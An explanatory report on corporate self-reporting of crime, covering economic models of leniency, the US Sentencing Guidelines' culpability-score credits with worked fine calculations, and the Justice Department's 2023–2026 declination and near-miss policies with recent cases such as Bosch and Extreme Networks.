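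Courts and prosecutors then have the difficult task of deciding how much monitoring was enough. If they set the standard too low, companies will do too little, and if they set it too high or leave it vague, companies may waste money on compliance. Arlen and Kraakman accept this but reply that even a badly drawn duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. The scheme also depends on companies being able to pay. Arlen and Kraakman cite the economist Mark Cohen's finding that more than a third of the organizations convicted in federal courts from 1984 to 1990 lacked the money to pay for the damage they had done.

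### When the person deciding has more to lose

In a large company, managers decide whether to report, while shareholders pay the fine. The example so far leaves this out by treating the company as a single person trying to spend as little as possible. At a detection probability of 50 percent, reporting saves the manufacturer $15 million on average, and a manager who owns 1 percent of its shares gains $150,000 of that. But if the same manager approved the bribes, reporting could lead to dismissal and prison, while staying silent would give the manager an even chance of avoiding both.

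Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers bear much of the burden of policing but don't directly pay the company's fines. They argue that this makes every form of corporate liability less effective but doesn't change which form is best. Their remedy is to add incentives for individuals, such as penalties for supervisors or rewards for employees who report. Pay may not be enough to align managers' interests with the company's. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, views civil liability and private pay arrangements as having limited effects on managers' behavior.

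*Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) works out how to divide leniency between a firm and its staff. In its model, each firm has one employer and one employee. The employee can gain from an act that harms both the employer and the public, such as skipping a time-consuming safety rule. The employer can pay the employee to behave, or tolerate the act and accept the risk. If an accident follows, the enforcer may audit the firm and punish both, but the employee has a chance to confess first.

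Suppose an offense has a 10 percent chance of being punished, with a fine of $10 million for the firm and $1 million for the employee. If both care only about average outcomes, Angelucci and Han find it best to fully forgive an employee who confesses and to charge the firm $1.1 million instead of $10 million. The $1.1 million is 10 percent of the two fines combined.

Forgiving an employee who confesses makes the act more tempting to him, but it increases deterrence by making the act more expensive for his employer to tolerate. Before the amnesty, an employer who tolerated the act faced an average fine of $1 million. Now the employee can go free by confessing, so an employer who wants silence has to promise to cover his $1 million fine if the enforcer catches him. That promise costs another $100,000 on average. The employer therefore pays $1.1 million on average whether the employee confesses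 or not, and more employers will decide to prevent the act instead. Cutting the firm's payment to $500,000 would make tolerance cheaper without bringing in additional confessions, because every employer who tolerated the act was already willing to encourage one.

If the employer discovers the act and reports the employee, however, the firm should pay $1 million, the same as its average fine for staying silent, and the employee should pay his full $1 million. Employees then have to worry about their employer as well as the enforcer. But once employers can monitor staff in this way, Angelucci and Han can no longer say in general how lightly to treat an employee who confesses.

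They point out that many real programmes do the reverse, protecting the staff of a firm that reports but offering little to an employee who comes forward alone. One defence, which they attribute to Hammond (2004), is that employees who share the firm's protection from antitrust charges will tell their superiors about a cartel so that everyone can apply together. Outside antitrust, the Justice Department demands that companies identify the individuals involved, which is closer to what the model recommends.

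The model assumes that the firm loses from the employee's act, which is true of embezzlement and often of careless safety work, but not of bribes that win contracts. It also leaves out cartels and assumes that the employer is never a suspect. In a real company, a guilty manager may sit on the committee that decides whether to report, and has a strong reason to block the report if people the company turns in face full punishment.

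An amnesty for individuals could weaken that manager's position. A subordinate who can escape punishment by confessing may do so whatever the manager wants, and the manager might then prefer to confess first. The board could also give the decision to directors who had no part in the misconduct. Neither solution works well in a small company where the owner committed the crime. But an owner-manager pays the company's fines out of his own wealth, so he can't protect himself at other shareholders' expense. Arlen and Kraakman cite a count by Cohen showing that more than 95 percent of the firms convicted between 1984 and 1988 were each owned by a few shareholders.

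### Whether the enforcer will do its part

Leniency also requires the enforcer to do things it may later prefer not to do, such as continuing to inspect companies that stay silent. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms with 200 violators, an inspection cost $500. Suppose the agency values catching a hidden violator at $5,000. It will inspect silent firms only if at least 10 percent of them are guilty. If all 200 violators confessed, the agency would stop inspecting, and violators who foresaw this would not confess.

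Under these assumptions, the two sides could settle at a point where about 111 violators confess and 89 stay silent. The 89 make up 10 percent of the 889 silent firms, just enough to make inspections worthwhile. The agency still learns of more than half the violations through confessions, but fewer than Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts, because they assume the inspection rate is fixed in advance. A legislature can come closer to their result by funding a set number of random inspections that the agency is not allowed to cancel.

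An enforcer can also investigate too much after a company reports. A company that confesses has broken at least one rule, so an hour spent investigating it further may uncover more than an hour spent on a company chosen at random. Some follow-up is necessary to stop companies from confessing only to the minor part of what they did. But if every report leads to a search of the company's whole business, a company may lose more by cooperating than it gains from the waiver. An enforcer can reduce companies' fear of such a search by stating in advance what it will examine after a report.

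The most direct worry is that the enforcer will take a company's confession and then impose the full fine. Once the enforcer has the evidence, it gains nothing more from that company by being lenient. Imposing the full fine could discourage the next company from reporting, but an official who will leave office in a year may care little about that.

Arlen and Kraakman consider a possible safeguard, a form of use protection that stops prosecutors from using a company's own findings against it but lets them use those findings against its employees. They doubt companies would trust it, because prosecutors who had learned of a crime from the company would have to ignore that knowledge and build their case against it from other sources. A rule keeping audit findings out of every proceeding is more credible, but it also protects the employees who committed the offence. A reduced fine for the company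 avoids both problems, because prosecutors can use everything they learn and the company only has to trust them about the amount.

A reputation for keeping promises can help prosecutors. Arlen and Kraakman explain that reputations are useful when a relationship has no fixed end and others can see whether someone has kept their word. They were writing about companies that threaten to police their staff, but the same conditions apply to prosecutors. If prosecutors publish each declination with their reasons, companies can check how they treated earlier reports. If they also publish refusals of credit, companies can judge how often reports fail to earn it.

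### When leniency adds to deterrence

Leniency is likely to strengthen deterrence under these conditions:

- A company that breaks the law and then confesses ends up worse off than one that obeyed it. Disgorgement secures this only if the company also bears other costs or a remaining fine, and if it cannot wait for a warning before confessing.
- The discount is no larger than necessary to obtain the report.
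- Concealing a known violation costs more than reporting it, and failing to look costs more than looking.
- Companies have enough assets to pay the higher penalties.
- Somebody who knows about the violation gains personally by revealing it, and the people it incriminates cannot veto the report.
- The enforcer keeps investigating silent companies and gives those that report the treatment it promised.

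## How do the US Sentencing Guidelines reward a self-report?

Federal judges sentence companies under Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines. For crimes covered by the chapter's fine rules, the judge works out a base fine from the seriousness of the crime, then multiplies it by a figure that depends on the company's culpability score, which reflects how much the company was to blame. Reporting the crime lowers the score and therefore the fine.

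The US Sentencing Commission could have tied fines to the probability of detection instead. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a review by the Commission's staff, describes a 1986 draft that set out two approaches. One emphasized a company's culpability and ability to pay, and the other emphasized the harm done and the likelihood of detection, much as Becker's reasoning would suggest. The Commission eventually based the multiplier on culpability and capped it at four. If the base fine equals the company's profit from the crime, a company that is caught pays at most four times that profit as a fine and gives up the profit too. Leaving other costs aside, a company that puts its chance of being caught below 20 percent still expects to come out ahead.

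### The base fine

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the base fine is the largest of three amounts: the company's pre-tax profit from the offence; the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. The judge determines the seriousness from the guideline for the particular crime. For fraud, for example, it rises with the victims' losses. The manufacturer that made $30 million from bribes would have a base fine of at least $30 million.

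The Commission revised the table for inflation in 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) gave November 1, 2026 as the effective date, and such amendments take effect automatically unless Congress intervenes. The revision raised the table figure for a level 29 offence from $15 million to $20 million. Judges still use the old table for offences committed between November 2015 and the end of October 2026, so it will probably apply to most corporate sentences for several years.

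These rules don't cover fines for environmental crimes, most food and drug offences, or import and export violations. Judges set those fines under general sentencing statutes, without a culpability score, so a company that confesses to illegal dumping earns no points for it. If a court finds that an organization existed mainly to commit crimes, it sets the fine high enough to take all the organization's net assets.

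### The culpability score

Every company starts with 5 points. The largest addition is for managers' involvement and depends on the company's size. A company with at least 5,000 employees gets 5 more points if a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. A company with ten employees gets 1 more point if someone with substantial authority did so. Similar misconduct in the previous ten years adds 1 or 2 points, as does violating a court order or probation, and obstructing justice adds 3.

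An effective compliance programme takes 3 points off a company's culpability score, and reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility can take off up to 5 more.

The score sets a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which are 1.00 and 2.00 at 5 points. Each further point adds 0.20 to the minimum and 0.40 to the maximum, until they reach 2.00 and 4.00 at 10 points. At zero or below, they are 0.05 and 0.20. The judge chooses a fine within the resulting range. The judge then adds any profit from the crime that the company has not already given up through restitution or other remedies, so a self-report reduces the fine but does not let the company keep its gains.

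### What earns five points, two or one

A company receives only the largest credit it qualifies for. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024) sets these conditions, in §8C2.5(g):

- **5 points:** the company reported the offence to the appropriate authorities reasonably soon after learning of it, and before it faced an imminent risk that the offence would come to light or that the government would investigate. It also cooperated fully and clearly accepted responsibility.
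- **2 points:** the company cooperated fully and clearly accepted responsibility, but made no qualifying report.
- **1 point:** the company clearly accepted responsibility, but did not cooperate fully.

The appropriate authorities are any federal or state law enforcement, regulatory or programme officials with jurisdiction over the matter. A report to a civil regulator can therefore earn the credit, although it generally would not count as a self-disclosure under the Justice Department's 2026 policy. The company must direct the report itself, so it gets no credit when an employee goes to the government alone. The conditions do not require the report to be voluntary, so as worded they could allow a company to earn the 5 points for a report that another law already required.

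To earn credit for cooperation, a company must start cooperating at about the time it receives official notice of a criminal investigation, and it must disclose everything relevant it knows. The main test is whether investigators can use the information to establish what happened and who was responsible. A company can still get full credit if particular employees refuse to talk, as long as the company did what it could.

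Pleading guilty before trial and truthfully admitting the conduct is normally strong evidence that a company has accepted responsibility. A company that denies the facts at trial, loses and then expresses remorse will not usually qualify for acceptance-of-responsibility credit.

### A worked example

The table compares two companies, each with a base fine of $20 million. The first has more than 5,000 employees, and one of its senior executives took part in a fraud. It starts with 5 points and gets 5 more for the executive's involvement, so its score is 10 before any credit. The second has no additions to its score. Fine ranges are in millions of dollars.

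| Credit earned | Score, starting from 10 | Fine range | Score, starting from 5 | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40–80 | 5 | 20–40 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | 9 | 36–72 | 4 | 16–32 |
| Cooperation and acceptance | 8 | 32–64 | 3 | 12–24 |
| Self-report, cooperation and acceptance | 5 | 20–40 | 0 | 1–4 |

Self-reporting halves the fine for the company that starts from 10 points and cuts it by at least 90 percent for the company that starts from 5. The rule subtracts the same number of points in both cases, but the fine falls by a much larger proportion for a company whose managers were not involved.

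The point reductions help the worst offenders least, because the multiplier stops rising at 10 points. If the company in the fraud case also had a recent conviction for similar misconduct and had violated a court order, its score would be 14. Self-reporting would lower the score to 9 and reduce the minimum fine from $40 million to $36 million, a saving of 10 percent. Cooperation alone would lower the score to 12 and leave the fine range unchanged, although the judge may consider a score above 10 when choosing a fine within the range.

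The maximum fine the law allows for the crime can also eliminate the credit. If the statute capped the fine at $20 million, the company that starts from 10 points would pay $20 million whether or not it reported itself.

### How delay forfeits the compliance credit

A company loses the 3-point reduction for its compliance programme if it learns of an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities. It may take a reasonable time to investigate first, and it need not report if it reasonably concludes that nobody committed an offence.

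If senior managers were involved, the company normally cannot get the 3 points, but it can if it meets four conditions. The staff who run the compliance programme must have direct access to the board or one of its committees. The programme must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were reasonably likely to. The company must have reported the offence promptly. None of the staff who run the programme may have taken part in the offence, condoned it or been wilfully ignorant of it.

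Suppose the company in the fraud case meets all four. Its score falls from 10 to 2, and its fine range falls to $8–16 million. If it instead keeps the finding to itself until investigators arrive and then cooperates, it loses both the compliance credit and the credit for reporting. Its score is then 8 and its fine range is $32–64 million, four times as high.

The rule gives a company more reason to report offences it has found than to look for them. With an effective compliance programme, the company that starts from 5 points would score −3 if it discovered and reported the fraud, and 0 if it never discovered the fraud but cooperated once the government did. Both scores carry the same multipliers, so the fine range is $1–4 million either way, although the judge may consider the negative score when setting a fine within that range. This is a version of the problem Arlen identified, in which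 a company gains little by finding an offence. The guidelines partly guard against it by counting a programme as effective only if it includes monitoring and auditing to detect crime.

### How often companies earn the credit

Companies almost never receive the 5 points for self-reporting. According to Grilli and colleagues, federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations from fiscal 1992 to fiscal 2021 and applied the fine rules to 2,421 of them. Among those 2,421 organizations, 1.5 percent (about 35) got the 5 points, 54.6 percent got 2 points for cooperation, 28.9 percent got 1 point for accepting responsibility, and 14.8 percent got nothing.

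Self-reports have also been rare in recent years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers the 36 organizations, out of 110 sentenced in fiscal 2025, to which courts are known to have applied the fine rules. None had reported itself. Fifteen had cooperated, 14 had only accepted responsibility, and seven had done none of the three. In fiscal 2022, two of 35 had reported themselves. The difference between the two years means little, because a group of 36 would contain no self-reporters more than half the time if the true rate were 1.5 percent.

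The compliance credit is rarer still. Only 11 organizations received it in the thirty years to 2021, none of which had reported its offence, and one received it in fiscal 2025. The 11 were about 0.5 percent of eligible organizations. People often compare them with all 4,946 organizations, which understates the share because about half were ineligible, as the courts did not apply the fine rules to them.

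### Is the credit too small?

One explanation for these figures is that the credit is too small to make reporting worthwhile. The company that starts from 10 points pays at least $20 million if it reports, and at least $32 million if it stays silent and cooperates only after it is caught. Counting only the fine, it should report if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 62.5 percent (20 divided by 32).

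The company that starts from 5 points faces a minimum fine of $1 million if it reports and $12 million if it waits and cooperates. On the same basis, it should report if the chance of detection is above about 8 percent. So if companies decided only on the size of the fine reduction, those with low starting scores should report often.

About 42 percent of the organizations sentenced under the fine rules received no points for managers' involvement. Few received points for anything else, so most of that group started from a culpability score of 5. Yet hardly any companies of any kind reported themselves.

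The other costs of reporting may explain why. Suppose each of the two companies would also bear $30 million in disgorgement, legal fees and collateral costs, whether it reported or was caught. The threshold rises from 62.5 to 81 percent for the company that starts from 10 points, and from 8 to 74 percent for the company that starts from 5. Cutting the fine by more than 90 percent makes little difference when the fine is a small part of the total.

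Some 70 percent of the organizations sentenced over the thirty years had fewer than 50 employees, and the median fine was $100,000. For an organization with a base fine of $100,000 and a starting score of 5, reporting rather than waiting to cooperate lowers the minimum fine from $60,000 to $5,000. The $55,000 saved might not cover the legal fees. In a firm with so few employees, the person who decides whether to report may also have committed the crime.

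The arithmetic therefore supports the view that the guideline credit on its own gives most companies too little reason to self-report. But a company that reports may hope for a better outcome than a reduced fine.

### Or do companies that report never reach a courtroom?

The Commission's figures cover only organizations that a court has convicted and sentenced. They omit companies that reported themselves and that prosecutors declined to charge, such as Akamai. They also omit General Cable, which signed a non-prosecution agreement, although prosecutors used the guideline range to calculate its penalty. Grilli and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence is only one way for the authorities to deal with a violation, and that the data cannot fully measure corporate crime.

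Because of this selection, almost any amount of self-reporting could produce the same share of self-reporters among sentenced companies. If prosecutors charge only one self-reporting company in a year, and courts convict it and 40 others that the government caught unaided, self-reporters make up one in 41 sentenced companies, or 2.4 percent. That share is the same whether 60 companies reported themselves that year or only two.

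Self-reporters were already rare among sentenced organizations before the Criminal Division made its first formal promises of leniency in 2016. It extended those promises beyond foreign bribery only in 2023. Courts had sentenced 4,282 of the 4,946 organizations by the end of September 2015. Even if every self-reporter in the data came from that earlier period, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the organizations sentenced under the fine rules then. This is some evidence that the promises don't explain why so few self-reporters were sentenced.

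The recent policies therefore cannot explain most of the shortage, but older forms of leniency might explain some of it. Antitrust immunity is older than the guidelines, so the first cartel member to confess should not appear in the data. Prosecutors in other fields could also drop a case against a company that had come forward, even without a written policy.

The 11 organizations with compliance credit also fit the selection explanation. A company that finds a crime through its compliance programme and promptly reports it is a strong candidate for a declination, so the companies with good programmes that still end up in court would mostly be those that the government reached before they reported. None of the 11 had reported, which is consistent with this explanation, but the group is too small to be strong evidence. At a self-reporting rate of 1.5 percent, there would be an 85 percent chance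 of finding no self-reporters among 11 organizations.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The credit is too weak by itself to persuade many companies to report, and those that do report have a good chance of avoiding a sentence. Measuring how much each contributes would require knowing how many companies reported and were never charged, which sentencing records don't include.

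## What does the US Justice Department promise companies that come forward?

Companies that report a crime and are never charged don't appear in sentencing records. Since 2016, the Justice Department has gradually made avoiding charges this way predictable enough for companies to plan on, provided they meet strict conditions on when and to whom they report.

### From a hope to a commitment

Before 2016, companies that reported foreign bribery had examples to guide them but no rule. Andrews and colleagues cite the telecoms company UTStarcom, which reported bribery in China and signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2009, and the oil services company Noble, which avoided prosecution in 2010 after reporting early. Under the pilot programme of April 2016, prosecutors could still refuse a declination (a decision not to prosecute) to a company that met the conditions, because of "countervailing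 interests" such as the involvement of senior executives. They could then take up to 50 percent off the bottom of the guideline fine range, compared with at most 25 percent for a company that had not reported.

When the Criminal Division extended its policy beyond foreign bribery in January 2023, it also increased the discounts on fines for companies that did not receive a declination. Companies that had reported themselves would get 50 to 75 percent off, and those that had only cooperated could get up to 50 percent off, twice the previous maximum. The Department of Justice said a declination was possible even in aggravated cases if the company reported "immediately" and its cooperation was "extraordinary", but it did not define either word.

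The May 2025 commitment to decline prosecution bound only the Criminal Division, so a company's prospects still depended on which office took its case. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan published their own programme on February 24, 2026, which gave aggravating factors less weight. According to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the department-wide policy of March 10 replaced that programme and the separate policies of the national security and environmental divisions. In its announcement, the Department of Justice said it wanted to give companies predictability and to reach the individuals responsible more quickly.

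### Three possible outcomes

The 2026 policy has three parts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under Part I, which covers declinations, prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct to them, cooperated fully and fixed the causes promptly, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must also give up its profit from the misconduct and compensate any victims.

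Part II covers "near-miss" resolutions, for companies that cooperated and fixed the problems but narrowly missed qualifying for a declination. Some reported in good faith but in a way that doesn't count as voluntary self-disclosure, while others have aggravating factors that call for a criminal resolution. Unless those factors are particularly egregious or numerous, prosecutors offer a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, require no outside monitor, and take 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range. The 2025 version fixed the reduction at 75 percent.

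In every other case, Part III lets prosecutors decide the outcome, including whether to seek a conviction. It covers a company that never reported and began cooperating only after the government found the crime. The 2025 policy capped the fine reduction for such companies at 50 percent, and Paul, Weiss's comparison of the two versions lists no change to that cap.

Cooperation takes a lot of work under any of the three. The Department of Justice explained in 2025 that a company starts with no credit and earns it by specific acts, such as naming everyone involved, volunteering evidence that nobody has asked for and translating foreign documents. The company can keep its lawyers' advice confidential. The 2026 policy adds that companies should make outside agents available for interviews. Covington warns that this may be difficult because the department has historically interpreted "agent" broadly.

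### When a report is in time

To qualify, a company must report misconduct before there is an imminent threat that prosecutors will learn of it or that it will become public. The report must also be reasonably prompt, though there is no fixed deadline. In 2023 Andrew Gentin, then a senior official in the department's Fraud Section, said that most companies that had disclosed within about six months had met this test. Albemarle disclosed after about nine months and failed it. The policy encourages companies to report before they finish their own investigations.

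A company that reports misconduct quickly can still miss out on credit for voluntary disclosure if someone else has already alerted the department. The aviation services company AAR reported foreign bribery before it knew that the government was aware of it. But foreign journalists had already written about irregularities, and an independent source had alerted the department, so AAR got no credit for voluntary disclosure. When it settled in December 2024, it received a 45 percent reduction in its criminal penalty for its early report, cooperation and corrective measures. Under the 2026 policy, a company in AAR's position could seek a near-miss resolution and a reduction of at least 50 percent.

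### Reports the law already requires

A report doesn't qualify as voluntary self-disclosure if the company already had a duty to make it, but this exclusion has narrowed. In January 2023, the Criminal Division applied it to a duty to report to anyone. Since May 2025, the wording has covered only a duty to report to the Justice Department, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, includes that narrower version in its summary of the 2026 policy.

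Under the present wording, a supplier whose contract requires it to tell a federal agency about any overbilling can still earn credit if it also tells prosecutors before the agency does. Reporting to both on the same day would be safest. A company that promised prosecutors in an earlier settlement to report any new crimes would still not qualify for credit by reporting them.

As worded, the 2025 text could allow even a company that had to report to prosecutors to avoid a charge and receive a large discount. It made a near-miss resolution available when a good-faith report failed to meet the department's definition of voluntary disclosure, which requires that the company had no duty to report.

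Withholding credit for required reports makes sense if companies obey the requirement, because the department would receive those reports anyway. If companies often ignore it, withholding credit removes an incentive that might have led some of them to report.

### Reports to the wrong office

A company that reports misconduct only to a regulator will generally not qualify for a declination, but prosecutors may count the report towards cooperation. A report to the wrong criminal office within the department still qualifies if the company acted in good faith.

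The distinction matters most in fields where companies are used to dealing with a regulator. An exporter that discovers an unlicensed sale might turn to the Commerce Department, which has its own disclosure programme. But on March 30, 2026, the Justice Department's National Security Division announced that companies should report any potential criminal violations of national security law to the division, according to Akin Gump's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process*. An exporter must therefore decide early whether a mistake might be a crime, often before it knows what its employees intended.

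### Whistleblowers and the 120-day rule

In August 2024 the department began a pilot programme offering awards to people who report corporate crime, to fill gaps left by other federal award programmes. It initially covered certain crimes involving financial institutions, foreign corruption by companies that do not issue US securities, domestic corporate corruption, and fraud against private health insurers.

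Whistleblower awards give companies more reason to report, but an employee who goes to prosecutors first could also cost the company credit for its own report. The department therefore added an exception for cases where an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the department. The company can still qualify for a declination if it reports within 120 days of the internal complaint, even if the employee reached prosecutors first. The 2026 policy tightened the deadline to "as soon as reasonably practicable", with 120 days as the limit.

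The exception helps only companies whose employees complain internally. If an employee goes straight to the government, the company may not learn of the problem until investigators arrive. A company therefore benefits from a hotline that its staff trust.

The 120-day period also doesn't help a company that already knew about the misconduct. Under the 2025 text, such a company had to meet the other conditions for voluntary disclosure, including reporting the misconduct reasonably promptly after learning of it. A company that had kept quiet about bribes for two years could not start a new 120-day period by waiting for someone to complain.

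### What makes a case too serious

The department has become vaguer about which offences are too serious for a declination. In 2023 its examples included involvement by executive management and a profit from the misconduct that was large relative to the company's overall profits. Those were the main reasons General Cable missed a declination in 2016. In 2025 the department dropped both examples and instead listed the nature and seriousness of the offence, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was, the harm it caused, and the company's criminal record. Prosecutors could still treat an executive's bribery as egregious, but they no longer have to start by counting it against the company. They may also recommend a declination despite aggravating circumstances, after weighing those circumstances against the company's cooperation and its efforts to fix the problems.

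The department has changed how it treats repeat offenders three times in four years. In 2022 it told prosecutors to focus on criminal settlements from the previous ten years and civil or regulatory ones from the previous five, across the whole corporate family. In 2025 the Criminal Division counted only criminal cases against the same entity for similar misconduct in the previous five years. The 2026 policy refers to a criminal case "either within the last five years or otherwise based on similar misconduct".

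Lawyers disagree about what that means. Andrews and colleagues think it covers any criminal case from the past five years, plus similar cases of any age. Covington thinks both the recent and the older cases must involve similar misconduct. If a company convicted of a customs offence three years ago now discovers bribery, it would have an aggravating factor on the first reading but might not on the second.

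### What each outcome costs

In the worked example on the guidelines, a large company whose senior executive took part in a fraud had a fine range starting at $32 million if it cooperated and accepted responsibility. The table applies the department's policy to that company, assuming the 50 percent cap for late cooperation still applies. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the company also gives up its profit in every case.

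| What the company does | Outcome | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in time, and prosecutors find no aggravating circumstances | Declination | 0 |
| Reports in good faith, but the report does not qualify | Near-miss resolution | 8–16 |
| Reports in time, but aggravating factors warrant a criminal resolution | Near-miss resolution | 5–10 |
| Cooperates fully, but only after the government finds the crime | Prosecutors' discretion | 16–32 |

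The third row is lower than the second because a timely report also earns guideline points, which reduce the bottom of the company's range to $20 million before prosecutors apply their discount.

A company would pay a $16 million fine under either the least generous near-miss resolution or the most generous discount for late cooperation. Under the 2025 policy, the near-miss fine would have been $8 million. A company unsure whether its report will qualify therefore has less reason to come forward than it had a year earlier, though reporting would still make it more likely to avoid a conviction and an outside monitor.

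Suppose the company made $20 million from the fraud and would bear another $10 million in legal fees and collateral costs, whether it reported or cooperated later. A declination costs it $30 million. If it stays silent, is caught and receives the full 50 percent discount, it pays $46 million in total. Reporting is worthwhile if the company thinks its chance of being caught is at least 65 percent (30 divided by 46). The threshold would be 48 percent without any discount for late cooperation, and 56 percent under the 25 percent cap of 2016. So when the Criminal Division doubled the maximum discount for late cooperation in 2023, it made silence more attractive to companies that could expect a declination if they reported.

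A company that expects only a near-miss resolution has less reason to report. With the most generous discount, it pays $38 million and the threshold is 83 percent. With the least generous, it pays the same fine whether it reports or is caught, so reporting saves money only if it avoids other penalties.

Those other penalties can be large. Suppose the company sells to the government and, if caught, would have a 50 percent chance of a conviction that costs it $40 million in lost contracts. Its average cost of being caught then rises to $66 million, and the threshold for seeking a declination falls from 65 to 45 percent. The promise not to prosecute may therefore be worth more to a defence contractor or a hospital group than to a company with only private customers.

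### The first cases

The Department of Justice first declined to prosecute a company under the new policy on March 19, 2026, nine days after announcing it. The company, Balt, had reported foreign bribery and agreed to give up about $1.2 million, according to the department's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation*. Balt settled with French prosecutors at the same time, and a US grand jury indicted two businessmen.

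The engineering company Robert Bosch received the National Security Division's first declination in June. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold more than $70 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US export licences. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* attributes the violations to compliance staff who were not equipped to advise on a complicated rule, and describes several missed chances to notice the problem after other companies raised it. Prosecutors nevertheless found no aggravating circumstances.

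Bosch gave up its profit of $11.4 million, part of which it could credit toward a civil fine of $36.2 million that it paid to the Commerce Department. In total, it paid at least $36.2 million, more than three times the profit. This meets the condition that a company should not come out ahead by breaking the law and confessing, but only because a second agency imposed its own penalty.

Campus Eye Management, which provided billing and other services to an eye-care practice in New Jersey, received its declination on July 29. The Department of Justice announced charges against the company's founder and former chief executive the same day, in *Fraud Division Resolves Fraud Investigation of Eye Care Group*. Prosecutors allege that he paid for patient referrals and billed the Medicare health insurance programme for unnecessary tests. He has not been convicted.

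Medicare and other insurers had paid about $3.7 million for such tests, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Prosecutors accepted $1 million from the company after a forensic accountant helped them check what it could afford. The chief executive's alleged role would have been one of the aggravating factors listed in the 2023 policy. But the company had dismissed him in March 2023, partly over the alleged fraud, so the person with the most to lose from a report was no longer in charge. The case fits the earlier argument that companies report more readily when the people under suspicion do not control the decision.

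The network equipment maker Extreme Networks narrowly missed a declination. Between 2018 and 2022, its Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for an anti-aircraft missile manufacturer owned by a company under US sanctions. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), a few employees in Russia allegedly hid the customer's identity from Extreme's compliance staff.

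A whistleblower brought allegations to Extreme Networks in April 2022, and the company investigated with outside lawyers. More allegations arrived some months later, so it reopened the inquiry. In October a journalist contacted the company with evidence that employees might have acted deliberately. The company reported to the National Security Division days before the journalist's article appeared. Prosecutors decided this was too late because publication was imminent, but they gave the company credit for trying to investigate the earlier, incomplete allegations.

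The case took another four years to resolve. On October 27, 2026, the company signed the first near-miss agreement under the new policy, paying a fine of $487,861 and forfeiting the same amount. By then, the company had produced nearly 400,000 documents about sales worth less than $500,000. The agreement runs for three years, although the policy calls for a shorter term.

Extreme Networks also paid $1.53 million to the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. According to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026), an AI-assisted blog on sanctions enforcement, the Treasury classed the violations as voluntarily self-disclosed. The Justice Department, however, did not consider the disclosure voluntary. The company's payments totaled about $2.5 million, more than five times the value of the sales. A declination would have saved it only the criminal fine, about a fifth of that total.

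### A civil offer to health-care companies

The corporate policy covers only criminal cases. In October 2026 the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services launched a separate self-disclosure pilot for violations of the False Claims Act, the main civil law against defrauding government programmes. Health-care organizations that disclose such violations may pay less than half the usual penalties, according to *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026).

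The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so a hospital that has overbilled Medicare already risks a lawsuit from its own billing clerks. Because the risk of exposure is so high, a modest discount could persuade many organizations to report. An organization that suspects a crime would need to tell criminal prosecutors too, because a report made only to civil enforcers generally earns no credit under the criminal policy.

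### Do companies that report pay less?

In 2016, General Cable received 50 percent off its fine after reporting itself, while Embraer, which did not report itself, received 20 percent off. The gap looks smaller in later cases. Albemarle in 2023 and AAR in 2024 each received 45 percent off, although neither had made a qualifying disclosure. If the fine range starts at $32 million, a 45 percent discount gives a fine of $17.6 million, compared with $16 million at 50 percent.

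Both companies had come forward, but too late to qualify, so their discounts probably overstate what a company that never reported could expect. Andrews and colleagues also point out that none of the companies that settled foreign bribery cases under the 2023 policy without a qualifying disclosure received the full 50 percent discount. Prosecutors reserved that discount for extraordinary cooperation.

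Comparing fines is a poor way to measure the reward for reporting, because the companies that benefit most pay no fine. Suppose ten companies report bribery. Eight receive declinations and pay no fine, and the two with the worst offences pay $16 million each. Ten other companies stay silent, are caught, and pay $16 million each. Comparing only the fines would show no difference between the groups, although the companies that reported paid an average of $3.2 million.

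The Department of Justice said in 2023 that a declination under its policy is a case it would otherwise have prosecuted or resolved criminally. Outsiders cannot check this, which makes counts of declinations hard to interpret. If prosecutors doubted the evidence or whether a jury would convict, the company may have given up its profit to settle a case it could have won.

Sullivan & Cromwell had identified only three declinations under the department-wide policy by the end of July 2026, and Extreme Networks received the first near-miss resolution in October. These cases show how prosecutors treat companies that report, but not whether the policy prompted reports they would not otherwise have received. Extreme Networks reported more than three years before the policy existed, and Balt's case ended within days of the policy's publication. Only cases in which companies discovered misconduct after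 March 2026 could provide evidence of new reporting, and if they take as long as the Extreme Networks case, some will not be public until 2030.

### The case for silence, and the department's reply

Lawyers who advise a client not to report usually recommend that it investigate, stop the misconduct and discipline those responsible, so it can earn the discount for late cooperation if prosecutors later contact it. Andrews and colleagues add that not reporting is easier to justify where US jurisdiction is doubtful or the time limit for prosecution has nearly expired.

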